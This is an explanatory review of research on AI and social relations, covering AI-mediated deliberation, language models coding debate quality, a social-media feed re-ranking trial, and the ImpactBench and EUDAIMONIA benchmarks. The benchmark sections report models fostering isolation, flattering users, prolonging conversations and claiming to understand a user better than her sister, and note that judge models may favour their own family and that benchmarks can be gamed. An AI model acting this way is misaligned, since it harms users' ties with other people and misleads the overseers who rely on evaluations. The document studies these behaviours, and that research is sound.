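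Discussion can improve without any change of opinion. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages in divisive online political conversations. The researchers randomly gave the assistant to one person in some of the conversations. The partners of people with the assistant reported better conversations, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Their positions on policy stayed the same, so measuring only opinions would have missed these benefits.

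Some critics of the Habermas Machine object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want people to organize deliberation around consensus, and that participants must be able to challenge how a system represents them. Others worry that a system designed to maximize agreement will cover up conflicts of values and hide whose views shaped which phrases.

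The DQI also somewhat favours compromise, although Steenbergen and colleagues describe consensus as an aim, not a requirement. A wheelchair user who refuses to give up half of a planned ramp would score 0 for constructive politics, however good their reasons.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, answer that common ground does not have to mean a single shared opinion. A statement can record what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would help with a later vote or negotiation. A language model can write such a statement, but the 2024 system chose statements by how highly members would probably rank them, so it would choose one that spelled out a disagreement only if members were likely to rank it highly. Developers who want disagreements recorded would need to require the system to include them.

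Another objection is that participants exchanged text with a machine, not with one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the procedure as a very controlled form of deliberation but notes that members collaborate indirectly through the shared statement. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

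In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may do little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people involved don't trust each other. But they also say that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them, and that a cheap online process could include many more of the people a decision affects. They regard it as an open question whether groups need personal ties to produce a good proposal and stick to it.

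That reply is stronger for a national policy than for the High Street. Asha and Dan will keep meeting after the council decides, and a well-worded statement wouldn't give them practice at disagreeing face to face. Software can also support conversation without replacing it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a Stanford platform where an automated moderator runs online discussions in groups of 5 to 12 people. In earlier research cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated such discussions as highly as ones with human moderators.

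### Equal voice and Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, argued that the democratic goals of equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation conflict. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to discuss anything. An online forum can be open to all and full of argument, but organized groups may dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but it has room for very few people.

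Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could ease this trilemma by making deliberation practical for large numbers of people. They have tested it only in groups of about five. For 1,000 residents, they propose 100 virtual tables of ten people. The system would combine the tables' statements in batches of ten, then combine the ten results into one. Residents could check the statements at each stage. The researchers warn that statements for large groups may be bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes any that nobody expressed.

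Equality of voice is easier to measure in an ordinary meeting, where observers can count who speaks, as they did in Sierra Leone's villages. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to the number of words each person spoke in committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The coefficient is 0 when everyone says the same amount and approaches 1 when one person does all the talking. If four people say 100 words each and a fifth says 600, it is 0.4. In one meeting, the chair spoke 60.5% of all the words. The DQI would not reflect this, because its participation score records only interruptions that speakers complain about or that result from a formal decision.

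The Habermas Machine prevents anyone from dominating in this way, because each member writes at most 200 words and each predicted ranking counts equally. But members have equal influence only if the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Tessler and colleagues warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Members could also misstate their opinions to steer the result.

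The public website Habermolt makes taking part easier by letting AI agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join discussions, write opinions and rank statements without the user present. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 when agents wrote the opinions from memory and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them may have been unusual, but the result suggests that some apparent agreement came from the language models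 and not from the people they represented. The researchers evaluated texts, so the results don't show whether users came to understand or trust each other better.

### Language models as coders

Coding a debate by hand is slow, and people don't always agree on the codes. In the Commons debate, two of the index's creators coded 56 speeches independently and gave the same code in 91.5% of 504 judgements. A third of those judgements were in categories where every speech got the same code, which inflates the figure. On the rest, the two coders agreed 87% of the time.

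Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The coders agreed on the level of justification for 73.2% of speeches. The reported figures imply that they would have agreed on about 30.4% by chance, so kappa was (0.732 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) = 0.61. They agreed on counterarguments for 89.3% of speeches, but kappa was only 0.56. Few speeches raised any counterarguments, so the coders would often have agreed by chance that the category didn't apply.

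Language models can code thousands of speeches quickly. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2025) found that models from OpenAI and Google applied the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to parliamentary debates about as reliably as human coders. The models did much better after seeing a few coded examples, and the improvement levelled off at 25 to 50 examples.

Shizgal and colleagues obtained weaker results when six models coded 100 Israeli committee meetings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha averaged 0.40 across the DQI's categories and was only 0.08 for level of justification. Insults are easier to notice than missing steps in an argument, and the models agreed much better on respect and decorum, with values of about 0.8 in some alternative scoring schemes.

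The study may understate what models can do, because they scored passages of up to 1,500 words with several speakers, instead of single speeches, and had no coded examples. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since six models can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked the DQI scores against ratings by a seventh model and found a correlation of 0.59. That model had matched human judgements on 82% of 50 short exchanges. The researchers had already discarded exchanges on which people disagreed, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

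Studies of online comments also find that accuracy depends on what researchers are measuring. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (2026) compared more than 50 automated measures with human coding of 3,862 comments on news videos. Newer methods, including GPT-4o, generally did better than older ones such as word lists, but how much better varied with the concept, and similar models sometimes performed very differently.

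Gillespie and Goddard (2023), in *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, reviewed 123 text-based indicators from 67 studies. They found that the indicators captured civility and rationality well (high construct validity). But reliability was middling to low, and the indicators were a poor match for outside standards such as other accepted measures (low criterion validity).

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for benchmarks of deliberative quality and suggests the DQI as one possible component. Such a benchmark would be easy to game if an assistant wrote or polished people's messages. For example, Dan could score 8 out of 9 by pasting in a paragraph he had barely read.

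In a more promising use of AI, people prepare with a chatbot and then talk to each other without it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a text discussion in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, their knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

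Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 SD higher on the DQI than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 SD higher than those that had written answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group had a better discussion than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents after the reflection. They tended to change their opinions during the reflection, while the others tended to change theirs after the group discussion. A survey taken just before and after the discussion might therefore have shown less change of opinion in the chatbot groups, even though their discussions were better.

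The researchers suggest that better justifications may partly explain the higher scores, but models in the Israeli study agreed least on the justification category. Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning that its own questions had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second model and had people check 108 messages. A stronger check would be for people to score whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

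## Social media feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility between parties

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The Habermas Machine worked with about five people at a time, but a change to a social media feed can reach millions. Platforms choose which posts to show each user largely by predicting what they will click on, like or watch, and critics worry that this favours sensational and divisive posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other ways of ranking posts would make Americans less hostile to the opposing party around the 2024 presidential election.

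### Five ways to rank a feed

The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking methods or to a comparison group that saw the platform's usual ranking. The comparison group's posts passed through the same server and took just as long to load, so loading time couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

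| Method | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20% of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician |
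| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed |

All five methods used language models to sort posts. Diverse Approval is the clearest example of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that appeals to groups that usually disagree. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The lower of the two ratings was the post's bridging score, and only posts that scored at least 3 could appear. Suppose a post mocking a Republican senator gets 5 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, while a post about hospital waiting times gets 3 for both. Both posts average 3, but their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so only the hospital post could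 appear. X uses a similar principle to decide which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts.

The researchers found three of the methods through a contest. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the finalists, academic judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries. The challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the judges looked for a plausible theory of how the new feed would affect people, an effect large enough to detect, and software fast enough to run while a page loads. The researchers added the two Uprank methods themselves. Those methods rely on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund that part of the trial.

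A classifier may not detect what its name suggests. The researchers dropped one for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a lecture with the same title as the paper she co-wrote, Budak (2026) discusses the project's reliance on toxicity scores as one of its difficulties.

### From a feeling thermometer to a polarization score

On a feeling thermometer, people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Social distance questions measure how close people would be willing to get to members of the group. In this trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

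The index of affective polarization combines the four answers. In this invented example, Ruth is a Democrat:

| Question | Ruth's answer | Average answer | Usual spread (SD) | Ruth's score in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards own party | 80 | 70 | 25 | +0.4 |
| Warmth towards other party | 20 | 30 | 25 | −0.4 |
| Comfort with friends from own party | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Comfort with friends from other party | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

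For each pair of questions, the researchers subtract the score for the other party from the score for the person's own party and halve the result. Ruth gets (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 for warmth and (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 for friends. Her index is the average of the two, 0.45. Someone who gave the average answer to every question would score 0.

Ruth's score could also fall because she likes Democrats less. If her rating of them fell from 80 to 60, the gap would shrink by 20 degrees, but she would feel no warmer towards a Republican neighbour. A study of relations between people should therefore report the two ratings separately.

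### Slightly less hostility, slightly worse experiences

| Outcome | Average effect of the new feeds |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization index | −0.027 SD (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Thermometer gap between parties | −1.5 degrees (p ≈ 0.06) |
| Quality of experiences on social media | −0.038 SD (p < 0.01) |
| Trust in people in general | +0.06 SD (p < 0.05) |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
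| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence | No significant change |

The new feeds made people very slightly less polarized. For Ruth, the average effect would be like her thermometer gap shrinking from 60 to 58.5 degrees and her friendship gap from 3 points to 2.94. About half of the change in the index came from warmer feelings towards the other party and half from cooler feelings towards people's own party, though neither half was statistically significant by itself. The rise in general trust is consistent with people becoming warmer towards outsiders, but it was a secondary outcome.

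The trial can't rule out equally small effects on the outcomes that showed no significant change. For empathy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.07 SD.

Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can reduce polarization without necessarily losing business. Time spent on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, or 11%. But the published time figures for all five methods are almost identical to those for the two Uprank methods alone, so they may not represent the other three. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, and a plain average of the five methods gives an increase of only about 8 seconds. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had defined the main measure as time on all three sites together. That total fell by 11 seconds a day, which could be due to chance. The evidence suggests that any loss of time would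 be small.

The questions about experiences covered four things in the previous two weeks: connecting meaningfully with others, learning something useful, being negatively affected by something, and seeing content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and seeing more news or having one's assumptions challenged can be unpleasant. The researchers had planned to report these questions as two outcomes but merged them into one index, so the result doesn't show whether people felt less connected to others, which would have been the most useful of the four findings for a study of relationships.

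### Two degrees on X and nothing on Facebook

An earlier experiment found a larger effect in much less time. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the same election. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, which included hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. After three days with normal feeds, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down the page. They were then 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more flagged posts became 2.5 degrees colder.

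Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap in warmth between parties. If about half of the change in the gap came from warmth towards the other party, as it did on the index, the comparable figure is roughly 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X.

The experiment on X had several advantages. It included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and on average 32% of the posts they saw were political. Pushing flagged posts down the feed reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%. The researchers also surveyed people the day after the week ended, before any effect had much time to fade. But the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), so the true effects in the two trials could be similar.

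During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried showing people less content from like-minded sources, removing reshared posts, and showing the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking. None of these changes affected polarization or political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

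One likely reason is that these changes didn't target hostile posts. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the newest-first feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The effects of these shifts could have cancelled out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also attributes the different results to the choice of algorithm. A recent experiment by Gauthier and others, cited by Stray and colleagues, supports this explanation. It switched users between X's own ranking and a newest-first feed and also found no effect on affective polarization.

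The platform may matter too. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, found that politics and news made up only a small fraction of what American Facebook users saw, which left little for a new ranking to change. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the new feeds began, the estimated effect on polarization fell to −0.015 SD, which could be due to chance. But when they excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, it stayed at −0.027 SD. Removing these heavier users should have reduced the effect if X were responsible for most of it.

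### When 1.5 degrees might matter

Researchers often express these effects as years of change in the gap between the parties. The thermometer gap between the American parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of the trend. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) similarly equates the two-degree change on X with three years of change. Both comparisons are fair, but the effects are small relative to the whole gap. The average gap in Stray and colleagues' trial was 40.4 degrees, so the new feeds closed less than 4% of it.

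A shift too small for anyone to notice can still affect many people if it reaches a whole population. Suppose a platform has 100 million users whose polarization scores follow a bell curve, and a new algorithm lowers every score by 0.027 standard deviations. The share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from 2.28% to about 2.13%, which means roughly 140,000 fewer extremely hostile people.

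The calculation assumes that the most hostile people change as much as everyone else. They might ignore the new posts, or the average change might come entirely from moderate people becoming slightly more moderate. It also assumes that a lower score changes how people behave. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and they acknowledge that other scholars see little connection between affective polarization and support for violence or undemocratic practices. A more direct test would be to ask people whether they had spoken to a neighbour from the other party.

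Stray and colleagues cite a review in which efforts to reduce polarization improved feelings toward the other party by an average of 5.4 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Most of these efforts were single sessions, such as a conversation or a video, and their effects tend to wear off. A platform could leave a new algorithm running indefinitely, so even if its effect were smaller, it might be worth more in the end.

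The trial gives some support for this, but less than its six-month length suggests. The last survey was in January 2025, about four months after the two Uprank methods began and three months after the others. The main estimate combines that survey with one just before the election, when some methods had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing or shrinking. Nobody surveyed participants again after the extension was removed, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasts once the old feed returns. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says the effects on X could likewise fade or build up over time.

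### If a whole platform changed

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone, partly because the extension didn't work on phones. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites with the extension, while half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. This is good evidence that the new feeds changed only a small part of what most participants saw, but it doesn't show that ten times the exposure would have ten times the effect.

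Another reason is that people influence each other. In other experiments cited by the researchers, less polarized users liked and shared posts that were less polarizing, so their friends' feeds would improve too. Journalists and politicians might also write more constructively if constructive posts reached more readers, as creators have adapted to earlier changes in ranking. This trial couldn't test either effect because it altered the feeds of scattered individuals, and the researchers believe it missed a benefit as a result. The trial of AI assistants at an imaginary firm missed a loss to the whole community for the same reason.

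People could also adapt in ways that undermine the algorithm. A campaign could learn to raise a misleading attack's bridging score by opening it with a personal story and a few respectful phrases. If a platform's feed became less enjoyable, some of its angriest users might move to a rival.

Randomizing whole communities would be a better test. Reddit, for example, could introduce a new ranking in randomly chosen discussion groups, then survey members of those groups and of the others. Several of the researchers are instead building feeds that anyone on Bluesky can choose. This will show whether people want the feeds, but measuring their effect would still require assigning people to feeds at random.

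### Dropout, pooled methods and ten outcomes

Recruiters approached more than 250,000 people to find the 9,386 who kept the extension for at least a week. Only 53% of those completed a later survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. People with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the comparison group, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison. But the results may not apply to people who refused to install the extension or soon removed it, and about 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

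The researchers had planned for about 1,500 people per method, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. The effects were less than half that size, so the main result depends on combining all five groups, as the researchers had specified in advance. The combined result shows that algorithms designed by experts reduced polarization on average, but a platform would have to pick one. Only two methods had statistically significant effects on their own, Add News (−0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042 SD), and the trial was too small to show whether they worked better than the others.

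Polarization was also one of ten primary outcomes, and the reported significance levels don't correct for the added risk of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The fall in polarization would then no longer be significant, but the decline in people's experiences would be. That correction is strict for polarization, since reducing it was the stated aim of four of the five methods. Even so, the evidence that the feeds made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile.

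### What carries over to AI assistants

The size of the effect found for feeds doesn't apply to AI assistants. A feed shows people what others have written, so re-ranking it can change whose posts they see and what those others choose to write next. An assistant writes its own replies to questions that users ask in private. It may affect how a user thinks of Republicans, for instance by explaining their reasons for opposing a policy, but it doesn't change how many people read her Republican neighbour's posts.

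The method also suits AI assistants. Outside researchers changed three platforms' feeds without the owners' help, and they could do the same with an assistant by adding instructions to each request. They might randomly assign some users to a version that explains how the other side sees a dispute, keep the delay the same for everyone, and survey users and their friends some months later. Detecting an effect of 0.027 SD in a simple comparison would take about 21,500 people in each group, by the formula used for the village trial. Surveying people before and after would reduce that number. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test far more easily than a university.

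Users' approval is a poor guide to how feeds or advice affect relationships. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which ranking posts by personal engagement left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method tested. Participants still rated those feeds as more insightful, just as people preferred the flattering assistants that made them less willing to apologize.

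A language model's judgement of the content isn't enough either. Diverse Approval showed people posts that GPT-4o-mini expected both parties to value, yet its estimated effect on polarization was the smallest of the five, at −0.011 SD, and the true effect could easily be zero. The researchers hadn't systematically checked the model's ratings against those of real Republicans and Democrats. Developers who use one model to score another's replies for their social effects would need to check the scores against people's own ratings, and then test whether better scores lead to better relations between people.

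## ImpactBench: scoring simulated conversations for their effects on people

Trials with people take months, and a developer may want to know within days how a new model treats its users. In a quicker method, one language model plays a user, the tested model responds, and a third model judges the conversation. The MIT Media Lab and partners at the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute launched ImpactBench in October 2026 to do this on a large scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports the first results, for ten models.

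A public website grades each model on an "AI Nutrition Label". *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes Pattie Maes of the Media Lab as saying that people can learn what is in their food from its label but have had no equivalent for AI systems.

### From an expert's concern to a pass or fail

Each ImpactBench metric describes one behaviour that a reader could look for in a transcript. Of the 809 metrics, 460 describe desirable behaviours, which a model must show to pass, and 349 describe harmful ones, which it must avoid. The metrics come from 26 benchmarks. Experts proposed some of these through an open call, and the researchers adapted others from existing tests, such as KORA, which covers risks to children.

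One of the harmful behaviours is when an assistant presents itself as the only one who understands the user. The example below follows this behaviour through each step. The researchers describe the conversation with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the metric's wording and the scenario plan are invented.

1. **Construct:** An expert worries that people will withdraw from friends and family if an assistant seems to understand them better. The expert submits a definition of the problem and evidence that it matters.
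2. **Observable behaviour:** A language model drafts a metric and researchers review it. It might read, "The assistant suggests that it understands the user better than other people do."
3. **Scenario and persona:** Another model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one, an adult is stressed at work and feels that their sister doesn't listen. The plan has the user ask in the third turn whether the assistant understands them better than she does.
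4. **Conversation:** Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. Gemini at first distinguished its responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".
5. **Verdict:** GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge model, receives the conversation and the metric's definition, and decides whether the behaviour occurred. It isn't told whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. Here the behaviour occurred, so Gemini fails.
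6. **Expert check:** People review a sample of the metrics, conversations and verdicts.

Each metric has six scenarios and there are ten models, which makes 60 conversations per metric and 809 × 60 = 48,540 in all.

The simulated user adapts to each reply, so no two models have exactly the same conversation, but the planned turns keep the conversations comparable. The researchers repeated a sample of conversations and checked whether the repeats covered the same planned points. With planned turns, 6.1% of comparisons showed a difference, compared with 18.9% without them.

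The simulated user is also told to provoke a failure. Experts on the team rated 81% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but judged that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The failure rates therefore don't show how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, where few people repeatedly ask an assistant whether it is better than a family member.

### Results for the social domain

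Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. The two figures come from different metrics, so the gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder.

ImpactBench divides its metrics into psychological, physical and social domains, which overlap. The social results were:

| Part of the social domain | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
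|---|---|---|
| Law | 75.5% | 52.8% |
| Culture and identity | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Environmental information | 47.9% | 31.1% |
| Whole social domain | 68.4% | 55.7% |

Much of this domain has little to do with relationships between people. A model can raise its social score by spotting legal deadlines or accurately describing a product's environmental harms. The row on social relationships is the most relevant, and the models differed most on it. The best model avoided the harmful behaviour in 83.3% of conversations and the worst in 17.3%.

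Models dealt constructively with a user's underlying grievance in 59 of 60 conversations. But they avoided encouraging social isolation in only 14, using pet names and endearments in eight, and inviting the user to continue or come back in one.

Small differences mean little with so few conversations per metric. For example, the researchers report that models undermined users' other relationships 6.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. Each age group had 30 conversations per metric, so the difference is two conversations.

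Some of the lowest scores may also result from badly designed metrics. On a benchmark about assistants intruding on a user's plans, all ten models failed every test of harmful behaviour. The researchers say they need to audit the metrics and verdicts before blaming the models.

### What a kappa of 0.667 means

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations on 18 metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. As with the coders of parliamentary debates, kappa corrects for chance agreement, which the two figures put at 50%:

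(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667.

The judge's agreement with the experts was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. If the judge and the experts had each passed 90% of conversations, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same 83.3% agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.07.

A kappa of 0.667 is fairly good, but it comes from a small sample. Finding a majority rating requires several ratings of the same conversation, and only 36 conversations had them, nine for each of four metrics. If the 83.3% agreement comes from those conversations, it represents 30 of 36, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. The rated conversations were also with an earlier set of models.

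One of the four metrics was whether the assistant encourages real-world social connection. Five experts rated nine conversations on this metric, and pairs of experts gave the same rating 70% of the time. Some asked whether talking to other people online should count as "real-world". Whether the assistant gave good advice to someone who is housebound and sees most of their friends on a screen depends on the answer. More raters or a better judge model wouldn't settle the question, because the experts disagree about what the metric should measure.

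Judge models can also be biased, and the Center for Humane Technology warns that they tend to be more lenient towards models from their own family. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation in ImpactBench, including its own. Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, had the highest overall pass rates, though they may deserve them. When the researchers had Luna judge 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them, but a biased judge can also be consistent. Repeating the scoring with judges from other companies would be a better check for bias.

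### EUDAIMONIA and messages from real users

*EUDAIMONIA* includes that check and relies less on invented users. Its researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The first release, in May 2026, tested 22 models, and the researchers have since added four.

The benchmark contains 969 opening messages. Real users wrote 322 of them, and language models rewrote the other 647 from real messages to make a bad reply more likely. Seven people tried to tell the rewritten messages from real ones and were right 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

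Each model answers a message once, and a judge model checks the reply against the relevant rules from a list of nine. The rules forbid behaviour such as flattery, invented life stories and tactics for prolonging a conversation. The rule that comes closest to measuring an effect on relationships forbids an assistant from presenting itself as a replacement for human connection. On average, the 26 models broke that rule in 63% of the checks.

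That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only messages where at least one older model had broken a rule, which makes them much harder than those in typical daily use. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models or tracking progress than for estimating how often models break the rules in daily use. Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest at 13.8%. More capable models did not always do better, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both broke the rules more often than Grok 4.7.

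When the researchers repeated the scoring with judges from OpenAI and Google, the models ranked in nearly the same order, but the violation rates changed. For tactics that prolong a conversation, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 49.3% of replies, while GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3%. A developer who switched judges between two releases could therefore appear to make great progress without changing the model.

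For the rule about replacing human connection, people agreed with the main judge on 77.5% of replies and with each other on 85%. Across all nine rules, minor rewording of a user's message changed the verdict in 22% of comparisons.

Both benchmarks make compromises to get enough conversations. ImpactBench can test any situation its researchers think of, but it will miss situations they overlook. WildChat shows what people typed, but its users may not be typical, and habits have changed since many of them wrote their messages. Only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, appears in both sets of results. It had the lowest scores in ImpactBench and was among the worst in EUDAIMONIA. This agreement is encouraging, but one model is too few to show that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

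### A better score and the same silence

Like other tests of an assistant's replies, both benchmarks leave out what happens after the conversation. Even if Gemini's developer trained it never to compare itself with people, the user with the stressful job might still take every bad day to the assistant and stop ringing their sister. Or the old version, despite comparing itself with people, might have calmed the user enough to ring her that evening.

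The benchmarks would also miss losses that involve no bad behaviour by the model, such as the conversation the payroll clerk didn't have with a colleague or the questions people stopped posting on Stack Overflow.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. They may test a drug by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for a slower one. A surrogate is useful if changing it reliably changes the real outcome. Researchers use blood pressure because many trials have found that lowering it prevents strokes.

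Other surrogates have failed badly. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, two of the drugs did suppress them, but patients given those drugs died more than twice as often as patients given a placebo.

The same could be true of an assistant's behaviour. Lonely people may talk to a model more affectionately, which leads it to use more pet names. Pet names would then be a sign of loneliness, and removing them might not make anyone less lonely.

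EUDAIMONIA supports its rules with consultations with more than 30 psychologists, lawsuits over deaths and other serious harm, and studies in which flattery and self-disclosure make people like each other more. This is good evidence that such behaviour could strengthen a user's attachment to an assistant, but much weaker evidence that attached users see less of their friends. The paper states that the benchmark measures precursors of harm, not harm itself.

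The comparison with a nutrition label has the same gap. A label that lists sugar helps shoppers because separate research has studied what sugar does to people. Most of the equivalent research on what ImpactBench scores has not been done yet.

### How to validate a metric

To validate a metric, researchers would have to change the behaviour and measure the outcome in people:

1. Build two versions of an assistant that differ in one behaviour, such as claiming to understand the user better than others do. Check that their scores differ on that metric and not on others.
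2. Use a lottery to decide which version each person gets, and let people use it normally for several months.
3. Measure how often they see or call friends and family. Ask some of those friends and relatives too, without telling them which version the person had.
4. Repeat the study with other assistants and other kinds of user, to see whether larger changes in the score bring larger changes in people's lives.

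Suppose researchers did this for three behaviours and got these invented results:

| Behaviour reduced | Change in pass rate | Change in weekly conversations with friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to understand the user best | +50 points | +0.4 |
| Invitations to come back | +50 points | +0.2 |
| Pet names | +50 points | 0 |

The first two metrics would be useful proxies, at least for these users, and the third would not. But a benchmark that weights every metric equally would give a developer the same credit for improving on any of them.

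No metric in either benchmark has passed such a test. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls linking scores to real outcomes "an essential next step". The closest thing to validation comes from experiments on sycophancy, in which flattering replies made people less willing to apologize. Those experiments measured intentions and did not use either benchmark's scores.

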